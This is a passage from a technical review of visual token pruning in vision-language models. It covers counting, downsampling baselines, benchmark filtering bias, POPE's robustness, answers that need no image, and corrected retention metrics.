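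Every stone on their boards fitted exactly into one patch, which made the objects unusually easy to tell apart. Che, Quan and colleagues found that learning to count discs took one pass through the training data when the discs lay at patch centres and 14 when they straddled patch edges. Models can therefore have trouble separating objects as well as giving the total.

Che, Xue and colleagues looked for the layer after which a model's count no longer depends on the visual tokens. They used pairs of images that differed only in the number of dots, and copied the model's internal states from its run on one image into its run on the other. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, replacing the states of the visual tokens changed the answer until about layer 15 of 28. After that, the information moved to the last token of the prompt, whose influence peaked at layer 23. FastV prunes after layer 2 or 3, long before this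 transfer. These results suggest that pruning after layer 23 should do little harm to counting, but the study did not test pruning.

### Why a small loss can be misleading

A counting test may not show much damage if most of its answers are small numbers. PixMo-Count and CountBenchQA stop at ten objects, and many everyday photographs have only one, two or three objects to count. If those objects are also large, pruning is unlikely to erase any of them.

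Frequent answers also inflate retained performance. Suppose "two" is the right answer to 40% of a test's questions, and pruning lowers a model's score from 60 to 55. Retained performance is 92%, but always answering "two" would score 40 without the image, so the model has lost a quarter of its advantage over that guess. TallyQA scores did drop substantially when Endo and colleagues removed the image entirely, so guessing can't explain the whole result. A coarse view of the scene might still be enough for many questions.

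Models that count poorly have less accuracy to lose, and some of their wrong answers can become right by chance. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) points out that overall scores combine these gains with the losses, and that examples unaffected by pruning may make up most of a benchmark. If pruning turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right by chance, the score falls by only two points.

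### The missing experiment

The evidence suggests that removing or pooling most visual tokens reduces accuracy only slightly on the counting questions in current tests, at least for models like LLaVA-1.5. It does not show that a model that counts well would still do so on crowded images with fewer tokens.

A direct test would report accuracy separately for each true count and each keep ratio. Computer-drawn images are easy to generate, so the test could use 400 for each count from 1 to 20, which would keep the standard error of each accuracy figure at or below 2.5 percentage points. Object size, measured in patches, would be fixed, and the keep ratios could be 100%, 50%, 25% and 10%. Qwen3-VL-8B would suit this test because its weights are open and it answered 89% of questions correctly on the realistic images from Che, Xue and colleagues, which contain up to ten objects.

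The test also needs a question-only baseline, where the model answers without the image, to show how much of the score comes from guessing. It should include random, attention-based and diversity-based pruning, and merging with and without the size correction, all with the original position IDs. Recording whether each wrong answer is too high or too low would help separate possible causes. If pruning mainly deletes objects, the model should count too few, and the shortfall should grow with the true count. If removing background distorts the proportions, the model should count too many even when every object still has a token.

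## When shrinking the image beats pruning

The simplest way to reduce visual tokens is to shrink the image, and on general benchmarks this often works better than pruning. In *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, Liao, Wang and colleagues compared downsampling with four published reduction methods on Qwen2-VL-7B. With 75% of the visual tokens removed, downsampling retained 91.0% of performance on average, while the other methods retained 82.7–84.9%. Liao and colleagues infer that general benchmarks are full of easy questions, and downsampling's high scores support this. They propose a filter, VTC-Bench, to select the hard questions. Scores on the filtered questions can't show that pruning is better on hard questions, because the filter selects the ones that downsampling gets wrong.

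### Matching the number of tokens

Dividing each side of an image by D divides its area, and so its number of visual tokens, by D². To match a method that removes a share C of the tokens, D must satisfy

1/D² = 1 − C.

Halving each side of an image keeps a quarter of the tokens, so C, the share of tokens removed, is 75%. Dividing each side by 3, 4, 5 and 10 removes 88.9%, 93.75%, 96% and 99% respectively. In Qwen2-VL each token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so a 560 × 448 photograph yields 20 × 16 = 320 tokens, and its half-size copy yields 10 × 8 = 80.

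Comparing shrinking with pruning requires a model that accepts images of different sizes. LLaVA-1.5 would enlarge a shrunken image to 336 pixels and still produce 576 tokens.

At 99% reduction, downsampling and pruning probably don't use exactly the same number of tokens. Liao and colleagues set a minimum image size of 3,136 pixels, which is four tokens. The images in MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions designed to require the image, average roughly 500 × 380 pixels, or about 240 tokens. One percent of that is between two and three tokens, so the model would have enlarged many of the smallest copies to meet the minimum, giving downsampling a slight advantage.

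### Downsampling against four methods

Liao and colleagues used six general benchmarks (GQA, MMBench in English and Chinese, MME, POPE and MMStar) and two text-rich ones (OCRBench and ChartQA). The table gives average retained performance over all eight.

| Tokens removed | Downsampling | FastV | VisionZip | PruMerge+ | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91.0% | 83.2% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
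| 88.9% | 77.6% | 70.2% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 71.6% |
| 93.75% | 71.0% | 62.1% | 62.2% | 59.5% | 63.2% |
| 96% | 66.4% | 54.5% | 57.1% | 52.1% | 58.3% |
| 99% | 55.4% | 38.0% | 47.3% | 37.4% | 45.4% |

Downsampling's lead grows when 99% of the tokens are removed. It still scored 51.6 on the English MMBench, compared with 78.9 for the full model. VisionZip scored 40.5, and the other three methods scored between 23.7 and 30.8.

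About half of downsampling's lead at 75% comes from OCRBench. On the six general benchmarks alone, downsampling retained 94.7% and the other methods 90.2–91.7%, calculated from the published scores.

Downsampling also saves more time than pruning, because the vision encoder processes a smaller image and no selector has to score the tokens. Running all eight benchmarks took 8.5 hours with full images, 4.8 hours with half-size images and 7.0 hours with DART keeping the same share of tokens. DART took 6.5 hours even when it kept 1% of the tokens.

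Later comparisons are less one-sided, showing that downsampling is a strong baseline but that a good selector can beat it. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) reports that resizing video frames matched or beat every pruning method it tested on Qwen3-VL-4B at equal token budgets. In *Glance, then Select* (2026), shrinking images to 5% of their tokens retained 74.9% of performance on nine benchmarks, about the same as DivPrune's 75.8%. The paper's own method, which involves training, retained 83.8%.

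Easy questions explain why a shrunken image scores well, but not why a pruned one scores worse with the same number of tokens. One likely reason is that the shrunken image still shows every part of the scene. Another is that it resembles Qwen2-VL's training data, which included complete images of many sizes. The retraining by Yin and colleagues showed how much unfamiliar, incomplete grids can lower a pruned model's score.

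### Why charts and other text disagree

The two text-rich benchmarks give opposite results.

| Benchmark | Tokens removed | Downsampling | FastV | VisionZip | PruMerge+ | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (80.7 with all tokens) | 75% | 64.9 | 42.0 | 42.1 | 33.9 | 52.5 |
| OCRBench | 88.9% | 48.8 | 25.9 | 25.1 | 22.2 | 41.0 |
| OCRBench | 93.75% | 40.3 | 18.7 | 15.9 | 14.4 | 33.7 |
| ChartQA (81.6 with all tokens) | 75% | 65.0 | 58.1 | 66.9 | 56.2 | 52.7 |
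| ChartQA | 88.9% | 24.8 | 32.9 | 48.4 | 44.2 | 30.8 |
| ChartQA | 93.75% | 12.7 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 19.2 |

On OCRBench, downsampling clearly won at all three ratios. On ChartQA, it was close to the best method at 75% but then fell behind all four, and its score dropped 40 points between a half-size and a third-size image. Liao and colleagues say the pruning methods did better on ChartQA because they can keep text and numbers in full detail. That is plausible for charts, but it doesn't explain the OCRBench result, since those questions also depend on text.

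Text size probably accounts for much of the difference. Most chart labels are small and similar in size, so they become illegible at about the same point. A label 12 pixels high shrinks to 6 pixels at half size and 4 at one-third size. OCRBench mixes small print with single words and signs that fill much of the picture, so scores on it decline more gradually as the image shrinks.

How well pruning works also depends on the image's layout. Charts have a lot of plain background, so a selector can discard much of it and keep the labels sharp. A cropped word has little background, so losing one patch may remove a letter.

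The resolution of the original image matters as much as whether it contains text. In *VisionThink*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) halved the width and height of images given to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model retained 99% of its score on DocVQA, 84% on OCRBench and 79% on ChartQA. Scanned pages usually have many more pixels than charts made for the web, so their letters can remain legible after halving. The researchers graded ChartQA with a language model and human checks, because the usual scoring program marks "47%" as wrong when the reference answer is 47.

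Pruning also did better on charts and small text in a second study. In *Separating Action Allocation from Image Matching in Visual Token Routing*, Wang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ChartQA and TextVQA, weighted equally. With a quarter of the tokens, downsampling scored 76.4, while the pruning methods DivPrune and VisPruner both scored 80.5. With a ninth, downsampling scored 47.1, DivPrune 61.8 and VisPruner 58.6. But at a quarter of the tokens, DivPrune cut the estimated time per request by only 4%, while downsampling cut it by 49%. If the limit is time instead of tokens, shrinking the image less severely might still be better than pruning.

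### Splitting the questions in two

VTC-Bench first discards every question that Qwen2-VL-7B gets wrong at full resolution. It then tests the model on downsampled images and puts the questions the model now gets wrong in a hard group (Group A in the paper) and the rest in an easy group (Group B). The hard group grows with the compression ratio, because the model gets more questions wrong on smaller images.

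The paper's hard examples include finding the wettest month in Christchurch, which requires comparing twelve values on a chart, and counting the types of fruit in a bowl. An easy example is identifying what is at the top of a food web with four large pictures.

The table shows the range of scores for the four methods in each group, with 75% of the tokens removed.

| Benchmark | Hard group | Easy group |
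|---|---|---|
| GQA | 57.7–59.3 | 87.6–91.9 |
| MMBench | 42.4–54.8 | 93.8–95.9 |
| OCRBench | 21.2–40.2 | 46.2–70.2 |
| ChartQA | 35.0–51.2 | 69.0–87.3 |

This gap is a real finding because the groups were formed without using the four methods' answers. Questions that models still answer correctly after shrinking also tend to be answered correctly after pruning, so many of the same questions are hard under different kinds of reduction.

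On MMStar and POPE, the two groups have nearly the same average brightness, contrast and size, so these simple image properties do not explain the difficulty. Liao and colleagues did not repeat this check on the text-rich benchmarks, where letter height would be the obvious property to measure.

The easy group also contains evidence against pruning. On OCRBench, the four methods failed on 30–54% of the questions that the model had answered correctly from a half-size image. That image had enough detail to read the text, so the failures can't be due to a need for full resolution. The selector may have discarded parts of the words, or the model may have processed the text poorly with tokens missing.

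General benchmarks therefore do contain many easy questions, at least for this model and a moderate reduction. The best evidence is the model's score on downsampled images. If a model keeps about 95% of its performance on general benchmarks with half-size images, few of the questions it can answer need finer detail.

### Why the hard-group comparison is circular

Liao and colleagues go further and say that the trend "reverses" on the hard group, where advanced methods are "not only effective but necessary". Downsampling scores zero there by construction, because a question enters the hard group only if downsampling fails on it. The other methods score well above zero, but any method that gets a single question right will beat downsampling. If the group were selected by FastV's failures instead, FastV would score zero and downsampling would beat it.

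Guessing can produce the same pattern even when no method gets useful information from the image. Suppose a model guesses on 1,000 yes/no questions. It gets about 500 right at full resolution, and these pass the first step. It guesses again on the downsampled images and gets about 250 of those 500 wrong, and these 250 form the hard group. A pruned model that also guesses will answer about 125 of them correctly. It therefore scores about 50% on the hard group while downsampling scores zero, although both are guessing.

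At 99%, the four methods scored between 41.5 and 53.6 on POPE's hard group and between 17.8 and 28.8 on MMBench's. Guessing would score about 50% on balanced yes/no questions and about 25% on questions with four options, so these scores are no evidence that the methods preserved fine detail. (The MMBench group scores are too high to match the overall scores under the usual rotation rule, so they apparently count each question separately.)

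For yes/no questions, the hard-group score measures how often a method's answer differs from downsampling's, because downsampling answered every question in the group incorrectly. FastV's score of 44.3 on POPE means that it agreed with the downsampled model on 55.7% of these questions. If shrinking the image makes the model say "no" too often, the hard group will consist mostly of questions whose answer is "yes", and a method biased toward "yes" will score well.

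The filter is more useful for comparing the pruning methods with one another, since it did not use their answers. It widens the gap between VisionZip and FastV on ChartQA from 8.8 to 16.2 points at 75%. It may still favour some methods, because a method that fails on the same questions as downsampling will score lower than an equally accurate method that fails on different questions.

Wang and Wang tested how much the choice of filter matters. They scored Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 TextVQA images with downsampling and with DivPrune, each at a quarter of the tokens. To filter for hard images, they used the smaller 3B model and two other methods: VisPruner, and CARES, which chooses a resolution for each image.

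| Images | Downsampling minus DivPrune |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | −5.2 points |
| The 3B model is right with the original image | −3.9 |
| Of these, the 91 on which it fails with VisPruner | +12.6 |
| Of these, the 75 on which it fails with CARES | −31.3 |

Selecting images that one kind of method failed on, whether pruning or resizing, made the other kind look better. On TextVQA, the difference between the two filters was 44 points, with a 95% interval of 29 to 59. This bias appeared even though the filtering used a different model and different specific methods from the comparison. The shifts on ChartQA and GQA were much smaller and could be due to chance. CARES reduces some images more than others, so part of the TextVQA shift may come from how strongly each filter compressed the images.

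*MiCo* (2026) tests pruning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using the groups that Liao and colleagues formed with Qwen2-VL-7B. Changing the model should reduce the influence of the original model's lucky guesses, but the bias against downsampling remains.

### A symmetric filter

A fairer filter would select a question if any of the compared methods fails on it. Suppose the full model reliably answers 1,000 questions. Downsampling and a pruning method both answer 850 of them, only downsampling answers another 70, only pruning answers another 40, and neither answers the last 40.

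| Questions selected | Number | Downsampling | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 92% | 89% |
| Downsampling fails | 80 | 0% | 50% |
| Pruning fails | 110 | 64% | 0% |
| Either fails | 150 | 47% | 27% |

Either one-sided filter determines in advance which method wins. The last filter removes only the questions that both methods answer correctly, so it widens the gap from 3 points to 20 but can't change which method is ahead.

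The filter should also use repeated answers. To select training data for VisionThink, Yang, Li and colleagues had the model answer each question eight times at each of two resolutions. They labelled a question as needing high resolution only if the full image produced at least six more correct answers than the small one. If the model guessed at random on yes/no questions, about 0.2% of them would meet that condition, compared with the 25% that enter VTC-Bench's hard group in the guessing example. Repetition does not remove a consistent bias, such as answering "no" to every blurred image.

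*Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* uses random pruning as the filter instead. For each question that the full model answers correctly, it prunes the image at random ten times. It calls the question easy if at least eight of the ten answers are right and hard if three or fewer are. With 32 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens kept, 61% of the TextVQA questions were hard, while 83% of the ScienceQA questions were easy.

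Using several trials makes these labels more stable than VTC-Bench's, but random pruning can't be a fair competitor because its success rate defines the easy, medium and hard groups. For the same reason, its average over the three groups, weighted equally, hardly moved, from 56.1% with 128 tokens to 55.0% with 32, while the share of all correct answers that it preserved fell from 85.6% to 73.8%. The filter may also favour downsampling over pruning, as VisPruner's did on TextVQA, if it selects questions on which missing patches do particular harm.

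### Answerable from a coarse image or from none

VTC-Bench's easy group mixes questions that need only a coarse view of the image with questions that need no image at all. For example, a model may be able to see which animal is at the top of a food web in a half-size image, or it might guess the answer from the names in the options. The question would enter the easy group either way, but only the first case shows that the image contained redundant detail.

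Running the model without the image, as Endo and colleagues did, would make it possible to sort the questions that the full model answers reliably into three groups: those answerable from the text alone, those answerable from a coarse image but not from the text, and those answerable only with more detail. The no-image run would also need repeated answers to each question, since one lucky guess could put a question in the wrong group.

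MMStar gives a rough idea of the middle group, because its designers chose questions that require the image. With half-size images, the model's score fell from 57.1 to 50.1. If guessing scores about 25, the model kept 78% of its advantage over guessing, so a coarse view was enough for most of what it could do. With images a tenth of the original width and height, the model scored 33.8 and kept only 27% of that advantage.

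As pruning removes more of the image, a model may rely less on coarse vision and more on guessing from the text. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* looked at questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong with all its tokens but right in all five random-pruning trials. Of the questions corrected with 196 tokens kept, the model could also answer about 45% without the image. With 16 tokens kept, the share was 76%. These figures cover only the answers that pruning corrected.

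The same question applies to downsampling's score of 51.6 on MMBench at 99% token reduction. The shrunken images gave the model only a few tokens each. Those could still have helped, as a single visual token did for the models that Li, Goyal and colleagues trained to use one. But Qwen2-VL had no such training, and Liao and colleagues do not report its score without images, so we don't know how much of the 51.6 depends on the images.

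## POPE with three quarters of the tokens removed: redundancy, coarse vision or guessing

POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in an image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) removed 75% of the visual tokens at random from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, and accuracy fell by only about 3%. Their other experiments show that the models do use the image, but often answer that an object is present because it fits the scene. On several other benchmarks common in pruning papers, models can get much of their score without any image, so retained performance overstates how much visual information remains after pruning.

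### Three explanations for one small drop

Lan and colleagues used 300 POPE questions, 149 of which have the answer "yes". They deleted visual tokens just before they entered the language model. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B lost accuracy steadily as more tokens were removed. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did not, and both scored slightly higher with 25% of the tokens removed than with none. A 3-point change is only nine answers out of 300, so these slight gains could easily be chance.

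*Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* found a similar result with more questions and heavier pruning. LLaVA-1.5 kept a random 32 of its 576 visual tokens. Of the POPE questions it had answered correctly with all 576, it still answered 81% correctly in at least eight of ten trials.

One explanation is redundancy, meaning that several tokens carry the same evidence and it hardly matters which are kept. Another is that the removed tokens held detail found nowhere else, but a coarse view of the image was enough to answer. The last is that the model has a language prior and can guess from the wording of the question.

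The difference matters for anyone who wants to use a pruned model on other tasks. If the removed tokens were redundant, pruning should also preserve accuracy on harder questions about the same image. If POPE needs only a coarse view or a good guess, its scores are weak evidence of how well a pruned model will answer harder questions.

### Hiding or degrading the whole image

To separate these explanations, Lan and colleagues changed the image itself. They blacked out the top half, or the top half and the bottom-left quarter. They also mixed each pixel with random noise, which they call blur. The table gives POPE accuracy for five of the seven models.

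| Model | Original | Half black | Three quarters black | 50% noise | 75% noise | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 87% | 77% | 90% | 65% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 87% | 81% | 89% | 60% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 86% | 80% | 93% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 89% | 80% | 78% | 54% | 57% |

The all-black image stands in for no image, because some of the models require an image as input. A model that answered from the question alone would keep its score of 94% or more whatever the image showed. All seven models fell to between 50% and 57% with the black image, so language priors alone cannot explain their normal scores.

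This result does not rule out guessing from the scene. A fork is likely in a photograph of a laid table, so a model could say "yes" without finding one. The black image removes the table along with the fork, so accuracy would fall to chance whether the model had been detecting forks or inferring them.

A score of 50% also doesn't mean the models guessed at random. When Lan and colleagues repeated the test with "unknown" as a third option, six of the seven models almost never said "yes" to a black image. They mostly said "no", which is the right answer for a black rectangle and also the correct answer to half of POPE's questions. Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of the very noisy images but for none of the black ones, so it apparently treated blackness as evidence that the object was absent. Models might guess more if the prompt had no image at all.

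Blacking out three quarters of the image lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 18 points, while removing three quarters of its tokens at random lowered it by about 3. Randomly chosen tokens still sample most objects, whereas a large black area can hide an object completely. The model's errors fit this explanation. In the three-option test with three quarters of the image black, it was correct on 95% of the absent objects but found only 61% of those present. Much of the model's tolerance for random pruning therefore comes from neighbouring tokens that carry similar evidence.

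The vision encoder probably adds to this redundancy by mixing information between tokens. Lan and colleagues found that tokens from different regions become more alike in the encoder's later layers. They suggest that this loss of distinct local detail explains why answers depend so little on it. But similar vectors can still differ in ways that matter, and LLaVA-1.5 locates objects fairly well when it has all of these tokens.

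The noise results partly support the coarse-view explanation. Random noise obscures small details more than large shapes, because it averages out over a large area. With an even mix of image and noise, six of the models lost only 3–7 points, and Gemma-3-12B lost 16. At 75% noise, all seven lost between 20 and 40 points, so answering POPE questions still requires a reasonably clear view of the scene.

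### Hiding or replacing the object

A more direct test removes only the object in the question. For questions whose answer is "yes", Lan and colleagues found the object with a detector and traced its outline with a segmentation model. They then blacked out either the object's pixels or the whole box around it. In a third version, an image-editing model replaced the object with an unrelated one and left the rest of the scene unchanged.

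The table shows how often each model still answered "yes". For comparison, the last column gives the same rate for ordinary absent objects in the test with the "unknown" option.

| Model | Original | Object black | Box black | Object replaced | Ordinary absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% | 1% |
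| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% | 12% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% | 4% |

Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" in 90% of cases when every pixel of the object was black. These answers may not be guesses, because the mask follows the object's outline. A black snowboard shape under a person on a snowy slope is good evidence of a snowboard, and most people would probably answer "yes" too.

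The black box removes the outline, but the models still said "yes" 44–84% of the time. Lan and colleagues count these answers as errors, although "yes" is a reasonable inference because here too the object might be behind the box.

Replacement is the fairest of the three tests because something else is visibly in the object's place. "Yes" answers from Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 74% with the black box to 35% with replacement, so many of its black-box answers were probably inferences about a hidden object. The remaining rates, 27–63%, are still far above the 1–12% for ordinary absent objects, so the models say "yes" more often to objects that belonged in the original scene.

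But models can't be relying only on guesses from the scene. Such guesses would cause many false alarms on POPE's hardest set, where the absent objects usually appear alongside those present, and models do well there. An edited photograph may hold stronger clues than an ordinary one, such as a player's hand still shaped to hold a bat. The test also used only 117 images, so each rate is uncertain by up to about nine points.

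These results weaken the case for POPE as a test of pruning. A selector could discard every token that covers an object, and the model could still answer correctly from the surroundings. The lost tokens would then look redundant, even though the answer was only predictable from context. MME's questions are harder to answer this way. With the box blacked out, "yes" answers on MME fell from 83% to 28% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 74% to 20% for LLaVA-1.5.

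### The margin between yes and no

Accuracy counts an answer as unchanged even if the model has become much less sure of it. Lan and colleagues therefore measured the margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word as the start of its answer. A margin of zero means that both answers are equally likely. The table gives the average margin for questions whose original answer is "yes", and converts it to odds by calculating e^Δ.

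| Image | Mean margin | Odds of "yes" to "no" | Mean p(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 96 to 1 | 0.93 |
| Object black | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 0.77 |
| Box black | 1.14 | 3 to 1 | 0.61 |
| Object replaced | 1.05 | 3 to 1 | 0.60 |
| All black | −0.14 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.47 |

Blacking out the object reduced the odds of "yes" to about a tenth and lowered its margin over "no" in 86% of cases. Most answers stayed the same because "yes" was still more likely than "no". The model therefore relies a good deal on the object's own pixels, even when accuracy doesn't reflect this.

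Pruning could weaken answers in the same way. Lan and colleagues did not measure margins after dropping tokens, so we can't tell from their 3% result whether the models stayed confident or only just kept the right answer. Margins are easy to record and would show answers weakening before any scores change.

The yes/no format does not fully explain the small losses on POPE, because partial damage to the image also lowered the score gradually on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 49.4% of the annotated objects with the original image, 36.5% with three quarters of it black, and 6.4% with all of it black.

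### Questions that need no image

Language priors explain little of the POPE score but much of the score on several other benchmarks. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested eight language models on multiple-choice benchmarks without the images. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA and 46.2% of those in AI2D, at least six of the eight models answered correctly.

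Some questions depend only on general knowledge, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" Others contain their own answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Models may also have memorised questions that leaked into their training data. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while the language model it was built from scored 25.7%. These findings led to MMStar. A filter removed questions that more than two of eight language models could answer, and human reviewers then chose from the rest.

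Newer measurements show the same problem in stronger models. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks, eight times each. The average score without images was 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU. They discarded 40.7% of the questions because the models answered them correctly too often from the text. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without the image, and the table lists these beside the 2024 figures for LLaVA-1.5.

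| Benchmark | Model | With image | Without image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.7 | 64.1 | 4.6 |
| MMMU | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.4 | 29.9 | 4.5 |
| AI2D | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.6 | 48.7 | 6.9 |
| AI2D | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.5 | 59.3 | 25.2 |
| MMStar | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1 | 26.6 | 35.5 |

Seeing the images raises LLaVA-1.5's scores on ScienceQA, MMMU and AI2D by only 5 to 7 points, so pruning can't lower those scores much. The same benchmark can be more informative with a stronger model. Without the diagram, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers more AI2D questions correctly than LLaVA-1.5 does, but it also gains nearly four times as much from seeing it.

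VizWiz has a different weakness. Some of its photographs, which were taken by blind people, are too blurred or dark for the question to be answered, so a model that responds "unanswerable" without seeing anything useful will sometimes be right. A small loss after pruning is therefore poor evidence that the remaining tokens represent the photograph well.

At the other extreme, models can rarely guess the contents of a form. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how much five commercial models gained from the image on ten sets of questions. The gain ranged from 1.2 points on a set of medical exam questions to 77.3 points on DocVQA. Large losses on documents after pruning therefore show that it removed visual information the model needed.

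### Recognised text in TextVQA prompts

In TextVQA, too, information about the answer can reach the model without the visual tokens, because the standard LLaVA-1.5 evaluation adds text recognised in the photograph to the prompt. Pruning papers often use the same settings. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (2025), which introduced VisPruner, does so for its LLaVA experiments.

Pruning does not touch this text, so a shop's name stays in the prompt even if a selector discards every token on the sign.

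The models that Li, Goyal and colleagues trained scored 58.2 on TextVQA with all their visual tokens and 41.7 with none, so a method that deleted the entire image would retain 72% of the full score.

Results for FastV differ widely between the two settings. In tests by Wen and colleagues, removing 75% of the tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5's score from 58.2 to 53.6, a loss of 8%. Their score with all tokens kept matches the usual result with recognised text in the prompt. Endo and colleagues left that text out, and a similar model's score fell from 54.9 to 31.8, a loss of 42%.

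The two tests used different vision encoders and pruned at slightly different layers, so the recognised text may not explain the whole gap. A clean comparison would test the same model with and without that text at each keep ratio. Until then, TextVQA scores obtained with recognised text supplied should not count as evidence that a pruned model can read.

### Subtracting the no-image score

A simple correction removes the part of a score that the model could earn without the image:

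corrected retention = (P − B) / (F − B),

where F is the score with all tokens, P the score after pruning and B the score without the image. Suppose a model falls from 90 to 85 on a benchmark where it would score 50 without the image. The usual calculation gives 85 / 90, or 94%. The corrected one gives 35 / 40, or 87.5%, so the model has lost an eighth of what it gained from seeing the image.

The table applies the correction to published results for FastV. The LLaVA-1.5 scores, with 192 of 576 tokens kept, come from *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025). The Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores, with 256 of 1,296 tokens kept, come from *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*. The no-image scores come from the separate studies above, so the corrected figures are approximate.

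| Model | Benchmark | All tokens | Pruned | No image | Retained | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ScienceQA | 69.5 | 67.3 | 64.1 | 97% | 59% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMMU | 36.3 | 34.3 | 29.9 | 94% | 69% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TextVQA | 58.2 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 90% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AI2D | 84.4 | 77.7 | 59.3 | 92% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMStar | 63.8 | 53.5 | 26.6 | 84% | 72% |

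After the correction, Qwen2.5-VL tolerates pruning almost equally well on AI2D and MMStar. It appears much more robust on AI2D by the usual measure because it could answer some of the questions without the diagram.

Applying the correction to Wen and colleagues' TextVQA result raises FastV's loss from 8% to 28%. This closes more than half of the gap to the 42% loss that Endo and colleagues measured without recognised text.

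The corrected figures are unreliable when the image adds little to the score. ScienceQA's image subset has 2,017 questions, so a score near 68 has a standard error of about one point. The full and no-image scores differ by only 5.4 points, so a one-point change in the pruned score moves corrected retention by 19 percentage points. The 59% in the table is therefore rough, and ScienceQA can hardly measure pruning damage in LLaVA-1.5.

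The correction also requires a metric that gives a sensible score to a model that cannot see the image. POPE papers often report F1, which is zero for a model that always answers "no". Subtracting zero changes nothing, so the calculation should use accuracy. B also depends on how the model responds to a missing image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the questions without images. Counting those as wrong would make B too low and retention too high.

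Average scores can still hide losses on individual questions. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* found that when Qwen3-VL-8B kept 20% of its tokens, wrong answers that became right (7.76%) nearly cancelled right answers that became wrong (8.85%). Counting only the questions that the full model got right avoids this problem and can change which method looks best. With 64 tokens on LLaVA-1.5, CDPruner had higher retained performance than SparseVLM (96.9% against 88.1%) but preserved fewer of the original correct answers (89.3% against 93.3%).

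### Which redundancy claims survive

The claim that POPE needs few visual tokens still holds after subtracting the score the model would get without the image. If LLaVA-1.5 falls from 94% to about 91% and would score 50% without the image, it keeps about 93% of its advantage over the no-image score. The subtraction removes what the model could guess from the question, but not what it can infer from a coarse view or a familiar scene. The result therefore supports a narrow claim, that most tokens are unnecessary for deciding whether a fairly large or predictable object is present.

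MMStar gives better evidence of redundancy, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores close to chance on it without the image. With a fifth of the tokens, VisPruner scored 56.8 against 63.8 for the full model, or 81% of the full model's score after the correction. A fifth of the tokens therefore keeps most of what this model gets from MMStar's images, although the loss is not negligible.

Claims based on ScienceQA, or on MMMU with a weak model, are unsupported because nearly the same scores are possible without the image. Claims about reading are also unsupported if they are based on TextVQA with recognised text in the prompt.

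In current models, whether most of a photograph's visual tokens are redundant depends on the question. Tokens that add almost nothing when the model is asked whether a dog is present can be essential for drawing a box around it. POPE and RefCOCO both draw their photographs from the COCO dataset. When Wen and colleagues removed 77.8% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens at random, the model retained only 23% of its performance on the RefCOCO family.

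## Searching for the best tokens to keep: is the information gone or badly chosen?

When a pruned model can no longer read a page or locate an object, the discarded tokens may have held information that the others lack, or the selector may have kept the wrong ones. Bad selection causes most of the loss when 10–20% of the tokens are kept. Cho and colleagues used about half an hour of GPU time per image to search for a good set of tokens. Qwen3-VL-4B, keeping only a fifth of its tokens, retained 96% of its performance with this search and 83% with the best of 14 existing methods. Li, Xie and colleagues tested InternVL3-38B with a tenth of its tokens, and it scored 32.1 on DocVQA when VisionZip chose them and 87.1 when IF-Prune did. When only 2.5–5% are kept, even the best selectors leave large losses on charts, infographics and grounding.

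### What one good subset proves

A selector's failure is weak evidence about what a token budget allows, because a better choice of tokens might have worked. But if some set of 200 tokens lets the model answer, then 200 tokens are enough, however hard that set was to find. Because the best possible set does at least as well as any set found by searching, the searched set's score is a lower bound on what is achievable, and its gap from the score with all tokens is an upper bound on the unavoidable loss.

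The bound applies to one model without retraining. Yin and colleagues showed that retraining can teach a model to use incomplete sets of tokens, so the true limit may be higher.

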